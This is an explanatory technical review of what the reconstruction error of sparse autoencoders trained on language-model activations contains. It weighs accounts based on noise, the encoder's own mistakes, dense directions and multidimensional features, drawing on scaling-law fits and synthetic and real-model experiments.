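# What the reconstruction error of sparse autoencoders consists of: noise, dense directions or non-linear feature geometry

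## What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained, and the accounts of it

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal states of a larger one, usually a language model. It approximates each internal state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers then try to label each direction with what it represents, such as French text or legal language. The approximation is never exact, and the difference between it and the original is called the reconstruction error. This error is a vector with the same number of dimensions as the original, but it has no labels, and researchers disagree about what it contains. Anyone who tries to learn what a model is doing from the labelled directions alone will miss whatever is in the error.

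### Activations, features and latents

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes each token through a stack of layers. The activation is the vector $x \in \mathbb{R}^d$ that the model computes at one layer for one token; $d$ is 768 in the smallest GPT-2 and 8,192 in Llama-3.1-70B. Researchers train most SAEs on the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. They train others on the outputs of each layer's two sublayers: attention, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP, which processes each token on its own.

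Two ideas motivate describing activations with a dictionary of directions. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation is a sum of feature directions, only a few of them active on any one token, where a feature is a property that the model itself represents. Superposition is the proposal that a model represents more features than it has dimensions, which works tolerably well if few are active together and their directions are nearly perpendicular. Given both, the natural next step is to recover the directions from a large sample of activations. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, traces the appeal of SAEs to this reasoning, but warns that the results reflect the assumptions built into the SAE as well as the network.

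An SAE has an encoder and a decoder:

$$f(x) = \sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\, f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the activation into a list of $M$ numbers, nearly all of them zero, where $M$ is much larger than $d$. The decoder multiplies each number by its own column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ and adds up the results. A latent is one entry in this dictionary of columns. Its direction is the column, and its activation value on a token is the number. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) uses "latent" rather than "feature" because a latent may or may not match a feature of the model.

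Training minimises a squared error plus a penalty on activity:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + S(f(x)).$$

The early SAEs used a ReLU for $\sigma$, which sets negative values to zero, and $S = \lambda\|f(x)\|_1$, a penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' values. This penalty pulls every positive value towards zero, so the reconstruction comes out too small. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, avoided the problem with the TopK variant, which keeps the $k$ largest values, zeroes the rest and needs no penalty. The JumpReLU variant gives each latent a learned threshold, leaves values above it unchanged and sets those below it to zero. Its penalty, $S = \lambda\|f(x)\|_0$, is proportional to the number of active latents, whatever their size.

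Two numbers describe the result. L0 is the average number of latents active per token (for a TopK SAE it is simply $k$). The fraction of variance unexplained, or FVU, is

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. An FVU of 0 is a perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 is no better than guessing the mean every time. Neither number means much alone. Reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches $d$, so a low FVU is an achievement only when L0 is low too.

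### A constant that growth does not remove

The dispute about the error goes back to a curve fit. In 2024 Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained TopK SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 and on models of the GPT-4 family, the largest with 16 million latents, and asked how the error falls as the dictionary grows. A pure power law would let it fall towards zero. They got a substantially better fit by adding a constant. With $n$ latents in the dictionary and $k$ active, the normalised error (the FVU, on activations they had first scaled to unit length) followed

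$$L(n,k) = e^{\alpha + \beta_k \log k + \beta_n \log n + \gamma \log k \log n} + e^{\zeta + \eta \log k},$$

and $n$ does not appear in the last term. With their GPT-4 coefficients that term comes to about 0.20 at 32 active latents and 0.18 at 128. The shrinking part, at 32 active latents and 16 million in the dictionary, comes to about 0.10. So on this fit two thirds of the error at their largest size was already beyond the reach of further growth, and merely halving the other third would take a dictionary some seventy times as large.

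Gao and colleagues write that it was not clear to them at first that their scaling law should have an irreducible error term. They tentatively suggest that activations contain other kinds of structure besides sparse features. In the extreme case of unstructured noise, error would hardly fall as the dictionary grew. A mixture of noise and features would bend the curve in the way they saw.

The constant cannot be a strict limit. Gao and colleagues themselves point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent could reconstruct everything, by keeping a latent for every direction an activation might take. Dorrell's analysis of very wide dictionaries reaches much the same conclusion, with every ray of data assigned its own concept. Such a dictionary is a list of examples and explains nothing, but its existence means the constant describes only the range of sizes people have trained, with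 some extrapolation. A very slow decline in error would look the same over that range.

The evidence for the constant also comes from few layers. Gao and colleagues fitted the GPT-4 law at a single layer, five sixths of the way through the network. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) revisited the question using 844 published SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. Most layers shared only two dictionary widths, too few to tell a constant from a slow decline, and they could identify a constant only at six layers with three or more widths. The rate at which error fell with width differed between layers, and they could predict it in part from the geometry of the activations. Neither result would be expected under a single universal law.

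### Dictionaries and error levels in 2026

The 16-million-latent SAE of 2024 is still far larger than the SAEs most researchers use. McDougall and colleagues at Google released JumpReLU SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. These SAEs have 16,000 to about a million latents and L0 targets between 10 and 150. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a similar suite of TopK SAEs for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with 32,000 to 128,000 latents and an L0 of 50 or 100.

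The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) can understate how much an SAE misses, as *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) shows. Language models produce a few enormous values, concentrated in a few dimensions and at a few token positions. Because of these values, between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers studied lies along one direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, and because the FVU is weighted by variance, it then looks excellent however poorly the SAE reconstructs the rest. The paper's SAEs for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models tested, that share ranged from 12% to 33% with 64 active latents. These SAEs are narrow, with four latents per dimension of the activation, so wider ones should do better.

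The overall FVU understates the error outside the dominant direction more in some published suites than in others. Delisle and Tan put the median ratio of error outside that direction to total error at 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, and at 1.02 to 1.05 for Llama Scope and the first Gemma Scope. For Qwen-Scope, the ratio is 98.8 on unfiltered text but about 1.03 once they drop the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme norms, which the suite's makers had also dropped in training. FVUs from different suites may therefore not measure the same thing.

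It is also not settled which parts of a model are hardest to reconstruct. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the residual stream and attention outputs of Qwen3-4B are reconstructed well, but the MLP outputs in intermediate layers notably worse. It suggests that features there are too entangled for a sparse linear sum. McDougall and colleagues found roughly the same FVU at all three places in the Gemma 3 models, so the pattern does not hold in every model. The proposed explanation is a guess, though it may be right for Qwen.

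### What must add up to the error

Some bookkeeping helps before the arguments start. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, begin from a weakened form of the linear representation hypothesis, on which only some of what a model represents takes the form of sparse directions:

$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, y_i + \text{Dense}(x).$$

Here $y_i$ is the direction of a feature and $w_i$ its size on the token at hand, zero for nearly all $i$. Everything else goes into $\text{Dense}(x)$, the dense part, be it noise, a non-linear representation or something nobody has thought of. (It is a wider category than a dense direction, which is a single direction that carries information on a large share of tokens.)

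Suppose the SAE has learned the first $m$ features, imperfectly, with directions $\hat{y}_i$ and sizes $\hat{w}_i$. Leaving the bias aside, its reconstruction is $\hat{x} = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \hat{w}_i \hat{y}_i$. Subtract that from the activation, and the reconstruction error falls into three terms:

$$x - \hat{x} = \underbrace{\text{Dense}(x)}_{\text{dense part}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=m+1}^{n} w_i\, y_i}_{\text{absent features}} + \underbrace{\sum_{i=1}^{m} \big(w_i\, y_i - \hat{w}_i\, \hat{y}_i\big)}_{\text{introduced error}}.$$

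Engels and colleagues print the bracket in the last term the other way round, which does not follow from their definition of the error as activation minus reconstruction. The mistake does not affect any of their measurements.

For example, a model might represent a token in a French contract with a "French" feature of size 3 and a "contract" feature of size 2. Suppose the SAE has a latent for French but none for contracts, and it reconstructs the French feature with size 2.5 along a direction slightly tilted from the true one. The error contains the whole contract feature, the difference between the true French feature and its reconstruction, and whatever else was in the activation.

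This decomposition always holds algebraically, because the dense part includes whatever the other terms leave. The empirical question is how large each term is, which nobody can measure directly because nobody has the list of true features. It can also be unclear which term an error belongs to. If the SAE has a good latent for contracts but TopK drops it on this token because $k$ others were larger, the loss counts as introduced error, even though it looks the same as an absent feature to a person reading the labels. A feature that needs two dimensions jointly doesn't fit any of the terms well. It is not a single sparse direction, but it does lie in a small linear subspace, and Engels and colleagues exclude anything that does from the dense part.

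### Absent features

The uncontroversial part of the error comes from absent features, which are sparse, one-dimensional features that the dictionary has not learned, mostly because they are rare. If a feature appears on a fraction $p$ of tokens with typical size $s$, and its direction overlaps little with the others, leaving it out adds about $p s^2$ to the average squared error, which the training loss penalizes. Using a latent for a feature that appears on one token in a hundred therefore reduces the error ten thousand times as much as using it for an equally strong feature that appears on one token in a million, so a dictionary of limited size tends to learn common features first.

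Two results that Engels and colleagues cite fit this. Templeton and colleagues studied families of concepts in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, such as chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, and found that how often a concept occurred predicted whether an SAE had learned it. Bussmann and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes and found that the larger ones contained features the smaller ones lacked altogether, along with finer-grained versions of features the smaller ones already had. These finer-grained latents can make a dictionary larger without covering any new part of what the model represents, as when a "base64" latent splits into separate latents for digits and letters in base64 text (an example Dorrell discusses).

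An SAE's nominal size also overstates how many latents it uses, because some permanently stop activating during training. Gao and colleagues saw up to 90% of latents die this way when they took no precautions, and 7% in their 16-million-latent SAE with precautions in place. They also found that larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, as one would expect if larger models hold more features.

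Some of the error certainly consists of features that a larger dictionary would capture. McDougall and colleagues assume this, and list as an open problem how much SAEs miss in this way and how much it matters. All of the error could be of this kind, if the tail of rare features is so long that the curve only looks flat. The constant term in the fitted curve is evidence against this, provided the extrapolation is reliable, because it implies that some error would remain at any dictionary size. The dispute is over what else the error might contain.

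### Four accounts and three questions

The accounts do not exclude one another, and most people in the dispute would grant each of them some share of the error.

The most deflationary account is that the reconstruction error consists of noise in the activations and the SAE's own mistakes. These mistakes come from an imperfect encoder and a training objective that rewards sparsity over accuracy. A large error would then mainly reflect the SAE itself. Dorrell lends this account some support by deriving several oddities of SAEs, including which features they can leave in the error, from the objective alone.

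Dense directions are a second candidate, since they carry information that is present on nearly every token, and a limit of fifty or a hundred latents per token suits only information that is usually absent. Some training methods make this problem worse. For example, McDougall and colleagues add a penalty that eliminates every latent active on more than 10% of tokens.

Some features are multidimensional, such as a circle on which a model arranges the days of the week. Because each latent has only one direction, latents must either combine on every token to locate a point on the circle or each cover one section of it. The second option leaves a gap between the point and the nearest latent's direction.

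Non-linear representations would be the most serious problem for the whole approach. In these, no fixed direction or small subspace carries the information, because the model encodes it in, for example, the size of a vector. No practical dictionary of directions would give such information its own label, and McDougall and colleagues still list finding "truly non-linear features" as an open problem.

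These accounts differ on three questions. One is how well a linear map of the activation can predict the error. Absent features and dense directions should be easy to predict if they lie roughly perpendicular to what the dictionary already covers, while introduced error should be hard to predict because the encoder that produces it is not linear. A linear map may also recover some of the noise, since noise is also part of $x$, so a good prediction does not prove that the predicted part means anything. Engels and colleagues could predict between 15% and 72% of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE.

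Another question is whether a different kind of dictionary reduces the error. It would be evidence for multidimensional features if giving each latent several dimensions reduced the error at an equal budget, and for dense directions if adding a small channel that is always on did so. A better encoder for the same dictionary can remove only the error caused by the SAE's own mistakes. Genuine noise should remain whichever compact dictionary is used.

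The last question is whether the model uses what the error contains. The usual test replaces the activation with the reconstruction and measures how much worse the model predicts text. When Gao and colleagues did this to GPT-4 with their largest SAE, the model's loss rose to that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same SAE looks better when compared with setting the activation to zero, because it avoids 98.2% of the increase in loss that zeroing causes. Neither figure shows what was lost, because the substitution removes the dense part and the absent features while also adding the autoencoder's mistakes.

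## The case that the error is noise and the autoencoder's own mistakes

Someone who trusts sparse autoencoders (SAEs) can accept every measurement of their reconstruction error and still deny that anything important is missing. On this view, part of the error is variation in the activations that the model produces but never uses, which an SAE should drop, and the rest comes from the SAE's own mistakes.

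There are decent reasons to expect unused variation. Features in superposition overlap, so a layer that reads one of them also picks up a little of many others. If the layer writes the result of that interference back into the residual stream, later activations will contain a large number of small, unintended contributions, and their sum would look much like noise. Earlier computation may also leave things behind. A layer need not erase what is already in the residual stream, so an intermediate result that layer 5 needed can survive to layer 20, where nothing reads it. (It was no mere noise at layer 5, so this argument only helps someone who studies the later layer.)

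### Why a sparse code leaves unstructured variation behind

Noise that is equally strong in every direction is called isotropic. A sparse code handles it badly because no short list of directions holds much of it. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove a bound on how much a TopK code can recover. They model an activation as

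$$h = a\,v_1 + b\,g,$$

where $v_1$ is one stable direction and $g$ is Gaussian variation over the other $k-1$ directions, with the same variance in each and an expected squared length of 1. The dictionary is as favourable as possible: it contains exactly these $k$ directions, all of unit length and perpendicular to one another (an orthonormal dictionary). The code keeps the $K$ largest coordinates and zeroes the others. Note that $K$ is now the number of active latents and $k$ the number of dimensions. If $R_K$ is the energy, or squared length, that the code recovers from the isotropic part, then

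$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[R_K]}{b^2} \le \frac{K}{k-1}\Big(2\log\big(2(k-1)\big)+2\Big).$$

Up to a constant, that is $K \log k / k$, or about 17% for $K = 50$ active latents and $k = 2,304$ dimensions, the width of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream. Including the constants loosens the bound to 41%. For Gaussian coordinates, a direct calculation gives a recovered share of about 15%. That is well above the 2% of the energy that 50 randomly chosen coordinates would hold, but it still leaves 85% in the error.

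A modest amount of noise of this kind would be enough to produce the constant in the scaling law that Gao and colleagues fitted. If isotropic variation made up between a fifth and a quarter of an activation's variance, it would leave an FVU of about 0.2 even if every feature were perfectly reconstructed.

Real dictionaries are not orthonormal and can have more latents than dimensions, so a bigger dictionary is more likely to contain a latent that happens to align well with the noise. The gain is small because the best match improves only with the logarithm of the number of directions. Going from 2,304 perpendicular directions to 73,728 random ones raises the share of isotropic energy that the single best latent captures from roughly 0.6% to 0.8%. Noise would therefore produce a curve that looks flat over any range of dictionary sizes that is practical to train.

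The theorem is of limited use in defending SAEs, because it explains why noise would end up in the error but gives no reason to think that what ends up there is noise. In Ma and colleagues' model, $v_1$ is a cue word such as "wait", and $g$ is the real variation between different ways of carrying out the same reasoning. They call the model simplified and use it only to motivate their experiments, but the mathematics is the same whatever $g$ represents. A sparse code drops variation because it is spread over many directions, whether or not the language model uses it.

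### Shrinkage

Shrinkage is the easiest of the SAE's own mistakes to calculate. It happens because an L1 penalty pulls the latents' values toward zero. For an orthonormal dictionary, Ma and colleagues derive the exact amount: a feature of size $a$ gets the value $\max(a - \lambda/2,\, 0)$. With $\lambda = 1$, a "French" feature of size 3 gets the value 2.5, which leaves a squared error of 0.25 along a direction the SAE has learned correctly. Any feature smaller than 0.5 gets the value 0.

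The same penalty makes L1 codes worse at recovering isotropic variation. With the same 50 of 2,304 coordinates active, shrinkage would leave the code reducing squared error by about 4% instead of 15%.

But shrinkage cannot explain the error in current dictionaries. The suites from Google and the Qwen team use JumpReLU and TopK, which avoid shrinkage, and they still have substantial error.

### An encoder that gets one pass

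An SAE's encoder computes the whole code in one pass, with a single dot product per latent. Older sparse coding methods solve an optimisation problem for each input, which is slower but can account for overlap between the active directions. The amortisation gap is the difference between the best code an SAE's encoder can give and the optimal code. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that this gap cannot be zero.

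For example, take three features in two dimensions, with directions 120 degrees apart. Suppose that at most two are active at once and that their sizes are never negative. Every activation then has exactly one correct code. To recover feature 1's size regardless of what else is active, the encoder needs a vector orthogonal to the directions of features 2 and 3. Those two directions span the plane, so no nonzero vector is orthogonal to both. If the encoder uses feature 1's own direction, it returns 1 when feature 1 is active alone with size 1, but 0.5 when feature 2 is also active with size 1. A threshold can turn off latents that should be inactive, but it can't restore the missing 0.5.

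The theorem applies to $N$ features in $M$ dimensions with at most $K$ active, where $K \ge 2$ and $K\log(N/K) \le M < N$, provided that projecting the features into $M$ dimensions roughly preserves the lengths of sparse combinations. Under these conditions an ideal method could recover the code, so the encoder is responsible for the failure. O'Neill and colleagues also report that more expressive encoders inferred codes substantially better on synthetic data with little extra computation.

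The theorem shows that a one-pass encoder must fail on some sparse codes, but it doesn't give the size of the gap. The encoder could still do very well on the codes that matter. Bad training can widen the gap further. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) points out that the gap closes only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough. For real language models the gap has to be measured, and Engels and colleagues found that gradient pursuit, a slower encoder, removed only a little of the error.

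### Imperfect directions

A latent's direction can also be inaccurate. If it has cosine similarity $c$ with the true feature, a share $1-c^2$ of the feature's energy remains in the error even when the latent's activation is the best possible size. That share is 19% at a cosine of 0.9 and 36% at 0.8, so a latent can match its feature closely enough to be labelled correctly and still contribute substantial error.

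Ordinary training choices can make an SAE learn wrong directions. An SAE with fewer latents than the model has features gets a lower squared error by blending features that tend to occur together. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) argues that setting the wrong L0 also makes an SAE learn incorrect features.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested how well SAEs reconstruct activations when their latents' directions are restricted. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents and an L0 of 160 on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B. A BatchTopK SAE (a TopK variant that sets the budget per batch rather than per token) explained 85% of the variance with no restriction, 79% when every latent had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, and 43% when the directions were frozen at random.

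These directions were almost certainly wrong as descriptions of individual features. Korznikov and colleagues' bound implies a negligible chance that any given feature lies within reach of a restricted latent. Yet the restriction raised the error by only seven points, presumably because latents can compensate for one another's errors. So bad directions do increase the error, but the size of the error is a poor guide to how bad they are.

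### Error when every true feature is known

Synthetic data allows a cleaner test, because the experimenter knows every feature and can leave out anything dense or non-linear. In one such test, Korznikov and colleagues placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, all equally likely to be active, with 20 active on average. They gave the SAEs 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, both correct for this data. Three of the four SAE designs explained about 67% of the variance but found almost none of the features. With BatchTopK, 3 of the 3,200 features had a latent whose cosine similarity with them was above 0.8.

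So an FVU of 0.33 can arise even when the data contains only sparse, one-dimensional features. This is about the best support for the deflationary view. But the setting has unusually many active features, one for every five dimensions, compared with about one active latent for every 46 dimensions in an SAE for Gemma 2 2B with an L0 of 50.

The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features in the same data, so its dictionary was essentially perfect and its error came entirely from how the SAE used that dictionary. Some error was unavoidable because the SAE could use only 20 latents per sample, while the number of active features varied around 20. About 44% of samples had more than 20 active features. Even an encoder that made no other mistake would have had to leave out 1.8 features per sample on average, about 9% of those active.

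An L1 penalty has a similar effect. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, generated data from 512 features in 256 dimensions, with about five active at a time. With enough latents and a penalty in the right range, their SAEs recovered the features almost perfectly. This requires a positive penalty, which shrinks the latents' values, so those SAEs must have had some error too.

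When Korznikov and colleagues instead let the features differ widely in frequency, all four designs explained 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7% to 9%, nearly all of them common ones. This hardly counts as introduced error, because most of the features they missed were absent from the dictionary, even though it had room for them.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features are correlated, and some can be active only when a more general feature is. As classifiers for the true features, the best SAE's latents reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.88, against 0.97 for classifiers trained on the activations with the true labels. They conclude that the shortfall comes from SAE designs and training rather than from the linear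 representation hypothesis. However, their SAEs had only 4,096 latents, too few to represent every feature. They chose this size because real dictionaries are probably too small as well.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's most useful result for the noise account is that matching pursuit SAEs had the lowest reconstruction error of all the designs but matched the true features poorly. These SAEs choose latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before choosing the next. When the features were put into fewer dimensions, so that they overlapped more, the other SAEs explained less variance, while the matching pursuit SAEs explained more but matched the features less well. It seems the matching pursuit SAEs were using the wrong latents to fit the interference between the right ones. If the same happens in language models, some of an ordinary SAE's error is better left in place, because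 removing it will make the latents' labels less trustworthy.

### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Synthetic data may be unlike a language model's activations, so Heap and colleagues compared trained Pythia models with versions that had random weights but the same architecture and input text. They trained TopK SAEs on the residual streams of both, using models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The SAEs had 32 active latents and 64 latents per dimension. In one random version, they redrew every weight from a Gaussian with the mean and variance of its trained weight matrix. Another kept the trained token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input) and randomized the other weights. A third used the model before any training.

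The random models were often close to the trained ones on explained variance and on the cosine similarity between activation and reconstruction. Training the SAEs on more text or with different numbers of latents did not change this pattern. Scores for how well another language model could describe the latents were often similar too.

As a control, Heap and colleagues fed the trained model fresh Gaussian noise in place of each token's embedding. Reconstruction was often far worse, and the error tended to grow from layer to layer, whereas it fell in the other versions. We would expect this if isotropic variation is hard for a sparse code to represent. It also suggests that SAEs do well on random transformers because the input has structure that the network passes on.

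A random layer can preserve sparse structure already present in its input. Suppose the input is $x = Dz + \varepsilon$, where $z$ is a sparse list of feature sizes, $D$ holds their directions and $\varepsilon$ is noise. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives $Wx = (WD)z + W\varepsilon$, which has the same sparse $z$ with new directions $WD$. Heap and colleagues also found signs in toy networks that random layers make their inputs sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

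The experiment shows that an SAE's error floor need not reflect anything the model learned. A random transformer has learned no computation, yet an SAE can leave about as much of its activations unexplained as it does for a trained model. So if an SAE explains 80% of a trained model's variance, the other 20% does not necessarily contain computation that the SAE failed to capture.

Heap and colleagues compared only the sizes of the errors, and two errors of the same size can have quite different contents, so their result doesn't show that a trained model's error has no meaningful content. Even the parts that the SAEs captured differed. Latents from random models mostly responded to one token or a few, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues also used fixed dictionary sizes and didn't fit the kind of curve that gave Gao and colleagues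 their constant, so their comparison doesn't show whether a random transformer has the same error floor.

### What the error should look like if this account is right

If the error is noise, it should carry little information about any task. A classifier trained on the error to detect whether a statement is true, for example, should do little better than chance. The error should also have no specific effect on the model. In substitution experiments, replacing it with a random vector of the same length should change the output about as much as removing it does.

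Error that the SAE introduces is a harder case because it isn't random. When shrinkage turns a "French" feature of size 3 into 2.5, the missing 0.5 lies exactly along the French direction. A classifier could detect the language from this error, and removing it would probably affect the model more than a random change of the same size. The explanation that the SAE's mistakes cause the error therefore supports only a weaker prediction, that the error contains no information that the right latents, at the right sizes, would not also capture. It would count against this explanation if the error contained information that no latent represents, or if it affected the model's behaviour in a way that correcting the latents could not reproduce.

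## The case that the error is dense directions

Some information matters on every token. For example, a language model has to track how far into a sentence it is, because this affects the chance that the next token is a full stop. If the model stores this position along a fixed direction, the feature is linear, as SAEs assume, but it violates their other assumption, that only a few features are active at once. On this account, much of the reconstruction error consists of dense directions that carry information but are active too often for an SAE to include under its sparsity constraint.

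### How a sparsity budget drops weak, constant information

If a TopK SAE's directions are all perpendicular, each latent it uses removes exactly its own share of the squared error. The SAE then minimizes its error by using a direction only on tokens where that direction removes more error than the weakest latent it would displace.

Suppose the weakest active latent removes 0.4% of the activations' variance on a typical token, and 20 dense directions each carry 0.3%, spread evenly over tokens. Replacing that latent with one of the dense directions would raise the error by 0.1 percentage points, so the SAE leaves out all 20 on every token, which adds 6 percentage points to the FVU. Only a higher L0 would reduce this error. With a wider dictionary, the SAE could have a latent for each of the 20 directions and still never use them.

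A feature that appears on one token in a thousand, with a squared size of 5% of the variance when it does, contributes 0.005% on average, a sixtieth of what one of the dense directions carries. An SAE with room in its dictionary will still use a latent for it, because 5% is well above 0.4% on the tokens where it appears. A limit on dictionary size therefore favours common features, whereas features that are strong when present do better under a limit on L0.

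The 6% left in the error in this example depends on the even spread. If each direction's value were normally distributed with the same 0.3% variance, its squared deviation from the mean would exceed 0.4% on about a quarter of tokens. (The decoder bias supplies the mean, so no latent is needed for it.) An SAE that represented the direction on only those tokens would recover 72% of its variance, and the 20 directions would leave 1.7% in the error. So an SAE can partly learn a dense direction, using latents that are active on a sizeable minority of tokens and leaving the rest in the error.

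### Dense latents and the subspace behind them

SAEs contain dense latents, which are active on 10% to 50% of tokens, and most of them are hard to interpret. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE training creates these latents or they reflect something in the model. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 and 32,768 latents on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, its last layer. They then removed the subspace spanned by the dense latents from the activations and trained new SAEs on what was left, which learned hardly any dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of ordinary latents, the new SAEs learned dense latents as before. Longer training did not eliminate the dense latents either.

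This result makes it hard to argue that SAE training produces dense latents regardless of the data, but it doesn't show that each dense latent corresponds to a feature of the model. If a dense latent were a mixture of many sparse features, removing its direction would remove that mixture too. The layer is also unusual, since the share of dense latents is stable through the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and rises in the last two.

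Most dense latents come in pairs with nearly opposite directions. Sun and colleagues measure this with an antipodality score,

$$s_i = \max_{j \neq i}\ \cos\big(e_i, e_j\big)\,\cos\big(d_i, d_j\big),$$

where $e_i$ is latent $i$'s encoder direction and $d_i$ its decoder direction. The score could approach 1 because of a near-duplicate, but in practice it did so only when both cosines were close to −1. Most latents active on more than 30% of tokens scored above 0.9. The pattern also held in GPT-2, at an earlier layer of Gemma 2 2B, and for both TopK and JumpReLU SAEs.

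Dorrell explains the pairs by exactly solving the simple case of an SAE with an L1 penalty that encodes a single variable. If the variable sits at its minimum more than half the time, the best SAE uses one latent. Otherwise it uses two with opposite directions, one for values above the median and one for values below, and adding more latents doesn't help. According to Dorrell, the pairs disappear when latents can take negative values. So the SAE is splitting a line that exists in the model into two latents.

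Individual dense latents may be arbitrary in another way. The workshop paper *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* reports that SAEs trained from different random seeds learn the same dense subspace but different latents within it. Because dense latents are often active together, many sets of directions reconstruct the subspace about equally well, so an SAE may not learn the set the model uses.

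### What the dense latents represent

Sun and colleagues then sorted the dense latents in published SAEs for every layer of Gemma 2 2B, using one automated test per class.

| Class | Test | Where they appear |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Rank correlation stronger than 0.4 with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10, text position throughout |
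| Context-binding | When steering changes the topic of a continuation, over 75% of changes go the intended way | Middle layers |
| Nullspace | Over 20% of the encoder direction lies in the 10 directions that affect next-token scores least | Last layers |
| Alphabet | At least 90 of the 100 tokens that the latent most promotes, or most suppresses, begin with the same character | Dense only in the final layer |
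| Meaningful-word | AUC above 0.75 for predicting the latent's activity from whether the token is a noun, verb, adjective or adverb | Early layers |
| Principal component | Cosine similarity above 0.75 with the direction of greatest variance | Usually a single pair |

(AUC measures how well a predictor separates two groups, with 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.)

The nullspace latents have the clearest mechanism. The model computes its next-token scores by multiplying the final activation by a matrix, and some directions of the activation hardly affect the scores. Nullspace latents lie largely in those directions. They make up only 0.4% of latents at layer 25, but three quarters of them are dense, and these account for 40% of the layer's dense latents. The activity of one pair closely tracked the entropy of the model's prediction, which is high when the model spreads probability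 over many tokens. Removing the pair's direction lowered the entropy, and the effect shrank considerably when Sun and colleagues froze the model's normalisation step, which divides the activation by its overall size. Because of this division, a large value in a direction that hardly affects the scores makes everything else smaller and the prediction less certain. Other nullspace latents had negligible effects on entropy.

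Alphabet latents raise or lower the scores of tokens that begin with a given letter. Layer 25 has 114 of them, and the 21 that are dense make up about a fifth of the dense latents at that layer. Together with the nullspace figures, this implies that the SAE has between 100 and 125 dense latents out of 16,384. Each dense latent is active on more than 10% of tokens, so at least ten of them are active on an average token.

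Context-binding latents are active over long stretches of text, and what those stretches have in common changes from one text to the next. One pair at layer 12 seemed to separate casino facts from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations toward one latent of a pair while it continued a text. Another language model then judged whether the continuation was more like the earlier passages where that latent was active or those where the other was. With one pair at layer 13, 81.5% of the changes went the intended way. For the pairs that did best, the judge rated 2% to 5% of continuations unclear when it compared them with passages from the same text, and 53% to 80% when the passages came from other texts.

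These directions may work like registers that hold whatever topic is current. A fixed label for such a latent would then be wrong most of the time, even though the latent reconstructs the direction well. Sun and colleagues can't rule out that each latent instead represents one abstract property that nobody has named.

The six classes together cover less than half of the dense latents. Sun and colleagues suspect that some of the others are noisy sums of sparse features, but they cannot tell these from truly dense ones. Their classification also relies mainly on one model, with a single dictionary size and sparsity setting per layer. The tests have weaknesses too. For example, full stops and line breaks tend to occur together, so latents that track sentences are hard to separate from those that track paragraphs.

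### Position

Token position is the best example of dense information, because every token has a position and the experimenter knows it. Gurnee and colleagues had already found neurons in GPT-2 whose activity varies with position, in some cases as a sine wave. In *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* (2024), Chughtai and Lau studied the input to GPT-2 small's first layer, where each activation is exactly the sum of a token embedding and a position embedding. They could therefore average a latent's activity over every possible token at each position to isolate the effect of position.

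About 50 of the SAE's 24,576 latents were positional. The first few positions had latents of their own, and later positions shared latents that each covered a range. None of these latents needs to be dense, since each is active only within its own range, yet at least one must be active on every token if the SAE is to represent position at all. So an SAE can spend part of its budget on dense information without having any dense latents, and a count of dense latents can miss it. (The ranges are also a crude way to describe a smooth curve through several dimensions, so position in GPT-2 is multidimensional as well as dense.)

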